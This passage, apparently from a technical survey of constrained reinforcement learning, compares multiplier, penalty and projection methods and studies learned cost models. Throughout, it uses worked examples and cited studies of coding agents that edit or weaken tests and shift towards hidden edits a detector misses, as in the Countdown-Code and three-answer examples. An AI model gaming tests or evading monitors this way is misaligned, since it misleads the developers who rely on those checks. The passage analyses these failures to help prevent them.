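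### Violation on the way to the final policy

Two policies with the same final cost may have broken the limit by very different amounts while learning. CRAX measures this by averaging max(J_C − 25, 0)/25 over training, where J_C is the policy's cost and 25 is the limit. An agent with a cost of 75 for the first tenth of training and a cost within the limit afterwards would score 0.1 × 50/25 = 0.2. Costs below the limit do not offset costs above it in this measure, whereas they can in the theorem about average cost.

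The comparison covers four methods on the easiest level. The hinge penalty learned fastest on average, but it also had the highest violation on every task where any of the four broke the limit, except Point Circle. On the humanoid speed task, its average excess was more than the budget of 25. This could reflect a short period of very high cost rather than a long period slightly over the limit. The unconstrained agent's final cost on this task was 1,153, and spending a little over 2% of training at that level would be enough to produce such an average.

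PID control had less constraint violation than the plain multiplier on every task where either broke the limit, as the spring model predicts. Their final costs on the speed task, 14.3 and 12.0, don't show this. FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout the speed task, but it hardly learned to walk, with a final reward of 228 compared with more than 2,400 for the two multiplier methods.

On two tasks, no method exceeded the limit, because even unconstrained PPO ended within it. On two others, pushing a block and circling a point, all four methods exceeded it noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. CRAX doesn't include the fixed penalty in this comparison, so it can't show whether applying the full weight from the start reduces violation in practice.

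### Fixed weights in a video game

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) makes a similar comparison, using five seeds, in six tasks built on the game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen. In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval with five seeds was about 22% of the mean on either side, so small differences in reward in *HASARD* are not informative.

PPO with a multiplier stayed close to its limits but fluctuated around them, and often earned the lowest reward. PID control met the limits more consistently and usually earned more. In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at enemies among neutral characters, PID control had a lower cost than the plain multiplier (5.0 against 5.6) and earned about one and a half times the reward. The agent loses reward whenever a fluctuating multiplier rises too high, so a steadier multiplier can improve both cost and reward.

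The fixed penalty, again with a weight of 1, settled on a trade-off between reward and cost that did not depend on the limit. Sometimes the trade-off was good: on the second level of a weapon-carrying task, the fixed penalty earned a reward of 7.6 at a cost of 6, while the two multiplier methods earned 4.5 and 5.5 at costs above 50. The multiplier methods' limit also allowed this better policy, but they failed to find it.

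Tomilin and colleagues then trained the penalised agent with four penalty weights on the first level of every HASARD task. Each cell gives the reward followed by the cost.

| Weight | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage | Precipice Plunge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9, 50.5 | 109.6, 41.3 | 609.7, 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.1, 23.1 | 86.7, 33.2 | 441.6, 399.1 |
| 1 | 18.3, 6.0 | 64.8, 24.6 | 196.9, 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0, 0.0 | 30.4, 8.6 | 203.5, 1.2 |

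In Collateral Damage, the cost falls gradually as the weight rises, so a developer could search for a weight that meets a given limit. With a weight of 2, however, the agent in Remedy Rush stops collecting anything. In Precipice Plunge, the agent must reach the bottom of a cave by jumping, which hurts, or by taking the stairs. The cost drops from 399 to 2 between weights of 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the agent switches from jumping to taking the stairs. If so, a finer search might find no weight that gives a cost of, say, 100. This resembles the earlier case in which editing the tests was worth the same on every bug, so the edit rate fell straight from 100% to zero.

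### Limits of zero

With a limit of zero, the slack is never positive, so a multiplier can rise but never fall, not even slowly as in the opening example. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, with small values allowing unsafe behaviour and large ones making the agent permanently cautious. HASARD has versions of its six tasks in which any violation ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress, and PPO with a multiplier earned almost no reward in five of them.

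CPO's problem is that it ignores the reward while the policy is over its cost limit and can't get back within it in one step. With a limit of zero, this may last for most of training. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve a fraction β of the largest cost reduction the trust region allows, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. CPO is the special case where β = 1.

When the two-parameter agent has an edit rate of 3.69%, with g = (2, 1), b = (1, 0) and a maximum step length of 0.01, CPO's recovery step lowers the edit rate by 1 percentage point and leaves the repair parameter unchanged. With β = 0.75, the exact SB-TRPO update lowers the edit rate by only 0.75 points, but it also raises the repair parameter by 0.0066, about two thirds of a full step. The practical algorithm blends the best reward step with the best cost step, which here raises the repair parameter by only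 0.0006.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven robot tasks, setting every method's limit on violations to zero. They counted the episodes without violations and averaged the reward over all episodes, treating it as zero in any episode with a violation. In the first task below, a car drives in circles, and in the second, a robot moves between goals among many hazards.

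| Method | Car Circle, zero-cost episodes | Reward | Point Goal, zero-cost episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| PID control | 91% | 1.0 | 81% | −1.8 |
| CPO | 99% | 1.0 | 86% | −1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.1 | 34% | 2.2 |
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |

SB-TRPO combines the two numbers best, but nearly a third of its episodes in Point Goal still contain a violation. On the four hardest tasks, no method kept more than 93% of its episodes free of violations. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to sparse costs and noisy gradients, which affect every method, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment. PID control did poorly here even though it did well in HASARD. Its damping helps when the multiplier overshoots and then comes back down, but with a limit of zero the integral term can never decrease.

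Training with a small positive limit might avoid the problem, and Wagner and colleagues tried a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the other methods used up the allowance and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but again became less safe.

### Episodes over the limit late in training

A policy can also settle near its limit on average but still exceed it in individual episodes. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (*SteinGate*, 2026) trained agents on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25 and counted the episodes that stayed within it during the last fifth of training.

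| Task | CPO | SteinGate | CPO, return in compliant episodes | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 26% | 99% | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Car Goal | 26% | 100% | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| Point Circle | 78% | 99% | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Car Circle | 58% | 100% | 18.2 | 16.8 |

CPO limits the average cost, so these percentages alone don't prove that it failed. If 74% of episodes cost more than 25, the average must be above 18.5 but could still be below 25. However, Chemingui and colleagues also report frequent and sustained violations in CPO's cost curves, especially in Car Goal. CPO aims for a feasible policy at every update, so its weak results late in training are evidence that the approximations in practical code matter.

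SteinGate uses CPO's optimiser but has a different rule for when to stop optimising reward. It divides each episode's cost by the limit, caps the result at 1, and compares the recent costs with a reference distribution that the developer regards as safe. If the mismatch is too large, the next update only lowers the cost. The switch resembles CRPO's, but it depends on the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. The extra safety barely reduced the return on the two circle tasks but roughly halved it on the two goal tasks.

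### Multipliers inside GRPO

In language-model training the multiplier can also go wrong for a reason unrelated to delay, the normalisation effect that led Girgis and colleagues to standardise the reward and the cost separately. They prove that if a developer instead combines the two into S = R − λC and then standardises S, the result is the same as giving the separately standardised signals weights of

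σ_R/σ_S and λσ_C/σ_S,

where each σ is a standard deviation within the group, and σ_S itself depends on λ.

In a group of 16 attempts where half pass the tests and one of the passing attempts has edited the tests, σ_R is 0.5 and σ_C is 0.24.

| λ | Reward weight, combined first | Cost weight, combined first | Reward weight, separate | Cost weight, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
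| 2 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 1 | 8 |

Doubling λ from 4 to 8 barely changes the cost weight but halves the reward weight, so it shifts the balance against editing by weakening the task signal rather than by strengthening the penalty. If there were a second constraint, its weight would halve too. Its multiplier would then have to rise, which would weaken the first constraint. The distortion also varies from group to group, since σ_R and σ_C depend on which attempts the model samples.

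Standardising each signal separately removes this link. Some competition remains in the method of Girgis and colleagues, because they scale the weights on the reward and the constraints to add up to 1. This scaling keeps the updates from growing without bound as a multiplier rises.

#### Driving results

The driving benchmark mentioned earlier, which has a target of 99% compliance for each of three rules, tests both the constraint and the normalisation. Its score multiplies the results of several pass-or-fail rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, by an average of softer measures, such as progress and comfort. Breaking any rule reduces the scene's score to zero.

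| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | On drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Score used directly as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| Constraints, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constraints, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

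All four runs with fixed weights scored lower than the model did before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement comes from the constraints, with which the model scores 0.743 even when the signals are combined before being standardised. Standardising them separately adds 0.031 on real scenes and 0.080 on synthetic ones, which start the car from disturbed positions to test whether it can recover. PPO with multipliers does slightly better on the synthetic scenes, so the advantage over fixed weights does not depend on GRPO.

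The training curves show the distortion. When Girgis and colleagues combined the signals before standardising them, the weight on the drivable-area rule rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero. The model still missed its target, and its progress along the route kept increasing for a time. This is probably because attempts at the same scene mostly had the same result on the rule, which makes σ_C small and cancels much of the multiplier. When they standardised the signals separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At about 2,500 steps, collisions became more common, and the multiplier for collisions rose sharply in response.

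The final model reached 92.8% compliance on the test scenes, below the 99% target. The test scenes were deliberately hard, and the multipliers respond only to compliance on training scenes, so this gap doesn't show how close training came to the target.

### When each kind of violation matters

In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time. Wagner and colleagues therefore assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, and judge only the final policy. By that standard, the hinge penalty's heavy violation during training in CRAX doesn't count against it. Sometimes the simulator prevents the violation. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine industrial planning tasks. Existing algorithms handled some of them well but showed fundamental limitations on others. In two production-scheduling tasks, the simulator reduces an impossible order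 to a possible one and adds the difference to the cost. The cost therefore partly measures violations that the agent proposed but the plant never carried out.

When an agent learns from real users or on real hardware, every violation does harm that staying below the limit later does not undo, so the total excess matters. If each update in the opening example used 500 real episodes, an agent trained with the undamped multiplier would make about 164 test edits beyond the limit before its rate first fell below 1%, and one trained with the damped multiplier would make about 100. A developer training such an agent should start with a policy that already complies and a multiplier well above zero, and should block the worst actions outright.

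Language-model training usually falls between these cases. A coding agent that edits tests in a sandbox harms nobody, unless the sandbox gives it access to live services. But the agent also trains on its violations, and the habit may spread to other tasks, as it did in the fine-tuning studies on insecure code. The habit can also be hard to remove afterwards. In one CRAX experiment, agents trained without a limit for the first half of training and with a safe method for the second. On the hardest level of a robot-arm task, every method except FOCOPS still ended over the limit.

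Oscillation also affects which model the developer releases. In the undamped example, stopping after update 20 gives an agent that never edits the tests, and stopping after update 30 gives one that edits them in 1.7% of episodes. A developer can save several checkpoints and pick the one with the lowest measured rate, but that choice favours checkpoints whose batch happened to contain few violations, so the rate for the chosen checkpoint needs to be measured again on new episodes.

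## When the constraint is a learned estimate

Developers can't read every training episode, so they usually rely on a cost model to estimate how often a coding agent edits the tests. Training then adjusts the multiplier based on the model's output, so every guarantee for constrained training applies only to that output. For example, a theorem that the expected cost will end within 1% guarantees this only for the expected value of the estimated cost.

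The true cost of a policy π is the sum of four terms:

J_C(π) = measured average + sampling error + initial model error + growth in model error

Sampling error arises because the measured average comes from a finite batch of episodes, and it shrinks as the batch grows. The initial model error is the error in the cost model's estimates for the policy at the start of training. More episodes don't reduce it, but human labels can reveal it. The last term appears because training moves the policy towards episodes that the cost model scores wrongly, so no test before training can measure it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this process optimization amplification, in which strong optimisation turns small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

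### Errors in the measured rate

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 new episodes and find test edits in 10. The measured rate equals the 1% limit, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 1.7%. With 100 edits in 10,000 episodes, the bound would be about 1.2%.

Now replace the reviewers with a detector. It flags 80% of the episodes that contain an edit, which is its recall, and 0.5% of those that don't, which is its false-alarm rate. If the true edit rate is p, the share of flagged episodes is

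0.8p + 0.005(1 − p).

Training that holds the flagged share at 1% permits a true rate of (0.01 − 0.005)/(0.8 − 0.005), or 0.63%. The detector's errors happen to make the limit stricter than the developer intended. But if training moves the agent towards edits that the detector rarely flags, recall falls.

| Recall | Flagged episodes | True edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.0% |
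| 20% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 11% |

The training log is the same in every row. Running the same detector on more episodes would measure the 1% more precisely, but it would not show which row applies.

### Errors in the direction

A cost model also supplies the direction b that training should avoid, which can be wrong. Suppose the true cost gradient is (1, 0) but the estimate is (0.8, −0.6). The estimate implies that improving the second parameter, repair, reduces test editing. A detector could produce this error if it flagged edits less often when they accompanied a good repair.

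Suppose the constraint is active and the reward gradient is (1, 2). Its dot product with the estimated direction of increasing cost, (0.8, −0.6), is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so a step along the reward gradient appears to lower the cost.

| Rule | Update | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided constraint | (1, 2) | −0.4 | +1 |
| Two-sided projection | (1.32, 1.76) | 0 | +1.32 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | (0.2, 2.6) | −1.4 | +0.2 |
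| Penalty, weight 2 | (−0.6, 3.2) | −2.4 | −0.6 |

The one-sided rule leaves the gradient unchanged, so test editing rises at its full rate. Two-sided projection makes it rise faster, because it cancels an apparent reduction in test editing by adding a multiple of the estimated direction, which still points mostly towards more editing.

The penalty does best here. It subtracts the estimated direction regardless of the reward gradient, so it reduces the true cost whenever the true and estimated directions have a positive dot product. For the same reason, it also pushes hard along the mistaken part of the estimate. That happens to improve repair in this example, but in another it could teach the agent to disguise its edits.

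With the usual gradient of (2, 1), both projections give (1.2, 1.6). They remove only 40% of the gradient's component towards editing, although the estimate is just 37 degrees from the true direction.

### Limits on a learned harm score

*Safe RLHF* was one of the first projects to train a language model under a limit on a learned cost. Its reviewers compared pairs of answers and chose the more harmful one. They also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. The cost model learned to rank answers from the comparisons, and the labels set its zero point, with harmful answers scoring above zero and harmless ones below. A multiplier then kept the average score at or below zero.

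The team did this three times. In each round, reviewers labelled new answers from the current model, and the team trained a new reward model and a new cost model on them. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels.

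The human labels matter because the cost model was not accurate enough to confirm such a low rate. It classified 95.62% of test answers correctly in the first round but only 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two, after the researchers had added harder prompts. The result also reflects both the multiplier, which adjusted the weight on harm, and the new labels, which kept correcting the cost model on the kinds of responses the policy had shifted towards.

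A separate comparison better isolates the multiplier's effect. The team trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with the original model's. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The team tested no weights between 2 and 5, so the comparison doesn't rule out a good fixed weight in that range.

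#### How the error depends on the data

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives a bound on constraint violation that includes the error from learning the cost. The bound has three main parts. The first shrinks with more multiplier updates, and the second shrinks as people label more of the current policy's answers. The third depends on how well the comparison data cover the answers that the trained policies give.

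The coverage term is 1/√γ for an answer that never appears in the comparisons, where γ is a small regularisation constant. The term is therefore large for unfamiliar answers, and it falls as comparisons accumulate. The bound averages this term over the answers of every policy during training, so it loosens as the policy moves away from the data, reflecting the growth in model error. However, the bound gives no usable number for a language model, because it also grows with the total number of possible prompts and answers.

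A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons during training and adds a bonus that encourages the policy to try poorly covered answers. Its bound no longer depends on the original data's coverage. However, the bonus leads the model to produce unfamiliar answers, some of which may be harmful, and people have to judge them.

The experiments are less demanding than the theory. Because human feedback during training is expensive, one version fixes the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the adaptive version measures violation with a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The main evaluation uses another cost model from the same project, so it won't reveal violations that both models miss.

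### Whether a limit puts less strain on the estimate

One argument for constraints is that they give the policy less incentive to exploit errors in the cost model. Once the measured cost is within the limit, the multiplier can fall to zero, and training then stops rewarding the policy for finding answers whose cost the model underestimates. A fixed penalty continues to reward every reduction in the measured cost, whether or not the true cost falls.

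The argument is correct when the limit has slack. Suppose a harmless prompt has two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. The direct answer has a reward of 1 and a cost score of 0. The evasive answer has a reward of 0 and a cost score of −1, although it is no safer. If the average cost score must not exceed zero, both answers satisfy the limit, so the multiplier is zero. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the best policy gives the evasive answer 27% of the time. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty of 3 times the cost score raises this to 88%.

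When the constraint is active and its multiplier has settled at λ*, it acts like a fixed penalty with weight λ*. A larger penalty weight pushes the policy harder than the constraint does to lower the estimated cost, and a smaller weight pushes it less. A hinge penalty, like a constraint, stops rewarding further reductions once the estimated cost is within the limit, so the argument counts against weighted sums but not against penalties in general.

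A constraint can even push the agent to optimise against the detector harder than a fixed penalty would. Suppose the detector flags 0.5% of innocent episodes and the developer sets a limit of 0.4%. An agent that never edits the tests still exceeds the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. The agent can then lower its flag rate only by writing honest repairs that the detector is less likely to flag. A fixed penalty would also encourage this, but the pressure would not grow.

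#### Limits on the reward models themselves

The reward can be a learned estimate too. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to stop training from pushing a reward past its "proxy point". Higher scores go with better text up to this point and with worse text beyond it.

They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other used a classifier to check whether the reply had the same intent. An average of several other automatic text measures stood in for true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways of using the proxy points as thresholds:

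| Objective | Condition on the rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both rewards | At or below their proxy points | Stayed below them, but training was less stable and quality lower |
| Stay close to the original model | At or above their proxy points | Good quality, but the intent score drifted past its proxy point |
| Stay close to the original model | Exactly at their proxy points | Slightly better quality at the end |

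The middle row shows where the stopping argument can fail. An inequality constraint removes the direct pressure on a reward once it reaches its threshold, but training on the other reward can still push it further. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this drift may explain the slightly lower quality. The equality constraint prevented the drift by pushing the reward back towards the threshold from either side.

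The thresholds also had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low or too high reduced quality. Finding each proxy point separately also reduced quality, because the two rewards were correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to locate the points, then developed a method that searches for them during a single, longer run. Every version needs some access to the true measure of quality, but the constraint makes training less sensitive to duration. When training ran three times as long, the equality method was more stable than ordinary PPO with tuned weights.

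#### A direct comparison

*IR³* compares a penalty and a constraint on the same learned estimate of reward hacking. It starts with a language model that has learned to hack its reward. It reconstructs a reward that would explain the model's behaviour, breaks that reward into features, and uses labelled examples of hacking to sort the features into a clean part and a hacking part. It then retrains the model in one of several ways. In the table, the gap is the reward the model was trained to maximise minus the true reward, so a smaller gap means less hacking.

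| Retraining method | True reward | Gap | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Clean reward, penalty on hacking | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Clean reward, limit on hacking | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The penalty and the limit perform almost equally well, and the comparison is reported without error ranges. Removing the hacking features from the reward accounts for about 85% of the reduction in the gap, before any penalty or limit applies. Once hacking no longer earns reward, it matters much less whether the developer uses a penalty or a limit to discourage the hacking that remains.

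According to the paper, the constraint guarantees that hacking stays below a ceiling at convergence, but the ceiling applies to the reconstructed hacking score. The score separates hacked from ordinary answers well but not perfectly, and building it takes roughly 100 to 500 examples of the specific hack. The constraint therefore can't limit a kind of hacking that nobody has yet identified.

### When undetected violations still earn reward

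The stopping argument fails when violations that the cost model misses earn more reward, because training still pushes the policy towards them even if the constraint stops exerting pressure at the limit.

Suppose the coding agent faces a bug that it can't fix. An honest attempt earns 0. It can also edit the tests in a way that the detector always flags, or in a way that the detector never flags, and both earn 1. The starting model makes an honest attempt 94% of the time, a visible edit 5% of the time and a hidden edit 1% of the time. With β = 0.25, the exact formula for the best KL-regularised policy gives these results:

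| Training | Honest | Visible edit | Hidden edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Reward only | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| Limit of 1% flagged | 63% | 1% | 36% |
| Very large penalty | 63% | 0% | 37% |

Hidden edits are almost three times as common under the limit as under the reward alone. The ratio of hidden edits to honest attempts is the same in the last three rows, because the weighted cost penalises neither. When training suppresses visible edits, it divides their probability between hidden edits and honest attempts in that ratio. Even if the developer tightens the limit to zero or raises the penalty without bound, more than a third of attempts will still edit the tests.

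Training against a detector can therefore produce a model that misbehaves in ways the detector misses, and several studies of language models have observed this.

#### Routing gradients instead of penalising

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested a method that does not change the reward. They used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which a model can also tamper with the test. Their monitor flagged every attempt that replaced the test with a trivial one, but did not flag any other kind of cheating. Before reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

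With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test. Instead, in about 26% of attempts, it removed the check that each number appears only once. The result was similar for every penalty size. The monitor flagged no attempts, so a developer relying on it could have concluded that the model was honest.

The GRAFT method adds two sets of new neurons to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only one of them, the "forget" set. Otherwise it updates both. After training, the developer deletes the forget set. A flag determines which parameters are updated but does not change the attempt's reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding one. Before the deletion, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16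 percentage points more than it had before training. A model trained with the same extra neurons but without this routing of updates still cheated about 22% of the time.

Ward and colleagues did not test a constraint, but the penalised model's final policy would satisfy any limit on flagged attempts, including zero, so a multiplier would not correct it. Their experiments with a much smaller model in six simple environments support the same conclusion. In one environment, the model earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". Across the six environments, both penalising flagged answers and dropping them from training left high rates of undetected hacking. Dropping an answer adds no incentive to evade the monitor, so the remaining reward for undetected hacks was enough to cause this hacking.

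These results don't show how often penalties fail this way, because Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties do fail. GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the intended task. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned some useful skills in the forget set, which are lost when the developer deletes it. If the model cheats in every attempt, it never practises the real task. GRAFT works only if what the forget set learns from flagged hacks also covers or prevents unflagged ones.

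### A limit on distance from a learned policy

The KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point also relies on an estimate. Developers use the starting model as a stand-in for a trusted person, but it only predicts such a person's behaviour from data. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes a limit on KL divergence unreliable for a sufficiently capable agent.

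Suppose a trusted person would never begin some harmful course of action. The KL divergence from that person's policy to any policy that begins it is infinite, so any finite limit would rule out such a policy. A predictive model of that person has some uncertainty, and might give the harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always begins it then has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Once the action is under way, the model predicts that it will continue, so the later steps add little to the divergence. With β = 0.1, the total penalty is about 0.7, and a reward of 1 outweighs it.

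Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for base policies that make ideal Bayesian predictions. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor must assign some probability to many possibilities, and reinforcement learning can select whichever earns the most reward. They also trained a language model with a KL penalty and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly the predicted failure. This failure comes from the base policy the agent is compared with, and it can occur even when the threshold and the measurement are both correct.

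### Margins and confidence bounds

A developer can tighten the threshold to allow for a detector's errors, much as a margin below a known cost allows for an algorithm's errors. If the developer wants at most 1% true edits and believes that recall will never fall below 20%, the highest safe share of flagged episodes is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.695%.

This leaves little room, since an agent that never edits the tests already reaches 0.5% through false alarms. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.3% during training, the same limit permits a true rate of 2.0%. The margin is therefore reliable only if the detector deteriorates no further than the developer assumed.

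*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method of Moskovitz and colleagues with a reward model based on a language model. It takes the simpler approach of repeating the search for the proxy point several times and using the most conservative value.

#### A statistical test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, extended Safe RLHF with a confidence bound. They set aside some prompts before training. During training, they limit the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the model aims below the real limit. They then run the trained model on the reserved prompts and compute

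upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence level. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. If not, it returns no solution.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of the method returning a model over the limit is at most a chosen value. The proof requires that the sample average be approximately normal and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. They acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection or ask for harmful things more often than before.

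In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In a comparison of 100 answers, GPT-4 judged the new method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This comparison is more useful evidence because GPT-4 did not supply the training signal, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

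The bound covers only sampling error. The proof concerns the cost model's average output, and the 30 trials used the same cost model to decide which policies were safe. The training loss also doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF used. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

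*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That could catch rare answers with very high cost scores, but not harmful answers with low scores.

#### Several cost models

Confidence bounds can also reflect disagreement between models. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained policies against conservative combinations of several reward models. With PPO, this always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. The equivalent for a constraint is to use the highest of several cost estimates, or their average plus a margin that grows with their disagreement.

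This raises the measured cost in unfamiliar episodes if the models disagree there. But models trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake. In the three-answer example, five detectors that all miss hidden edits would give the same result as one.

### Fresh labels and held-out measures

New labels can correct the growing model error, provided that people label the right episodes. Checking only flagged episodes reveals false alarms but not missed edits. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged episodes from the earlier example. They would expect to find 0.4 edits if recall were 80% and about six if it were 20%, in which case the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. A few hundred labels can therefore reveal a failure that does not show up in the flagged rate. Reviewers need more information than the detector has, such as an independent set of tests, or they may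 miss the same edits.

The labels also have to measure the right thing. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study systems in which success requires several conditions, each with its own detector. For example, a coding agent might succeed only if it fixes the bug and leaves the tests alone. A developer could check the detector for test edits with the usual score, AUC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random success above a random failure. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

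Let q be the share of failures in which the agent left the tests alone. A perfect edit detector can't distinguish these from successes, so its AUC is

1 − q/2.

If half of the failures are test edits, a detector that identifies test edits perfectly scores 0.75. As the agent learns not to edit tests, bad repairs make up more of its remaining failures. When they reach 98% (q = 0.98), the same detector scores 0.51, barely better than chance. In an experiment with mathematics problems, a format checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 as the model learned the required format, although the checker could still identify badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

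A developer might respond by retraining the detector on the current agent's episodes. This can make the detector worse, because those episodes contain few edits to learn from. Even correct labels don't help if the new data contain almost no violations. On an external benchmark, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining made the detector worse at catching violations by other models and increased constraint violations in every paired comparison. They propose testing the detector specifically on edits and keeping old examples of edits in the training data. Safe RLHF took a related approach, searching for prompts on which the improved model still failed.

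Collecting new labels is expensive, so Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the existing reward estimate is accurate. They penalise the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. They reason that if two similar answers receive very different rewards, at least one reward is probably wrong. In one run with a language model as judge, the gradient became much longer just as the model began to exploit the judge and its true reward collapsed. Regularising the gradient prevented this.

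The same idea could apply to a learned cost, where a sudden drop in the score between similar answers would be suspicious. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their argument covers only sharp errors. A detector that misses every edit of one kind makes a broad, flat error, and the length of the gradient may not reveal it.

The remaining safeguard is a measure that isn't used in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and calibration checks, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Such a measure loses its independence if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between checkpoints or adjust the threshold.

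Human labels are also an estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes the gap between a reward model and the labels from the gap between the labels and what people want, but its experiments measure only the first. A reviewer who approves a repair because it looks correct adds to the second gap, and neither a larger sample nor a better cost model will reduce it.
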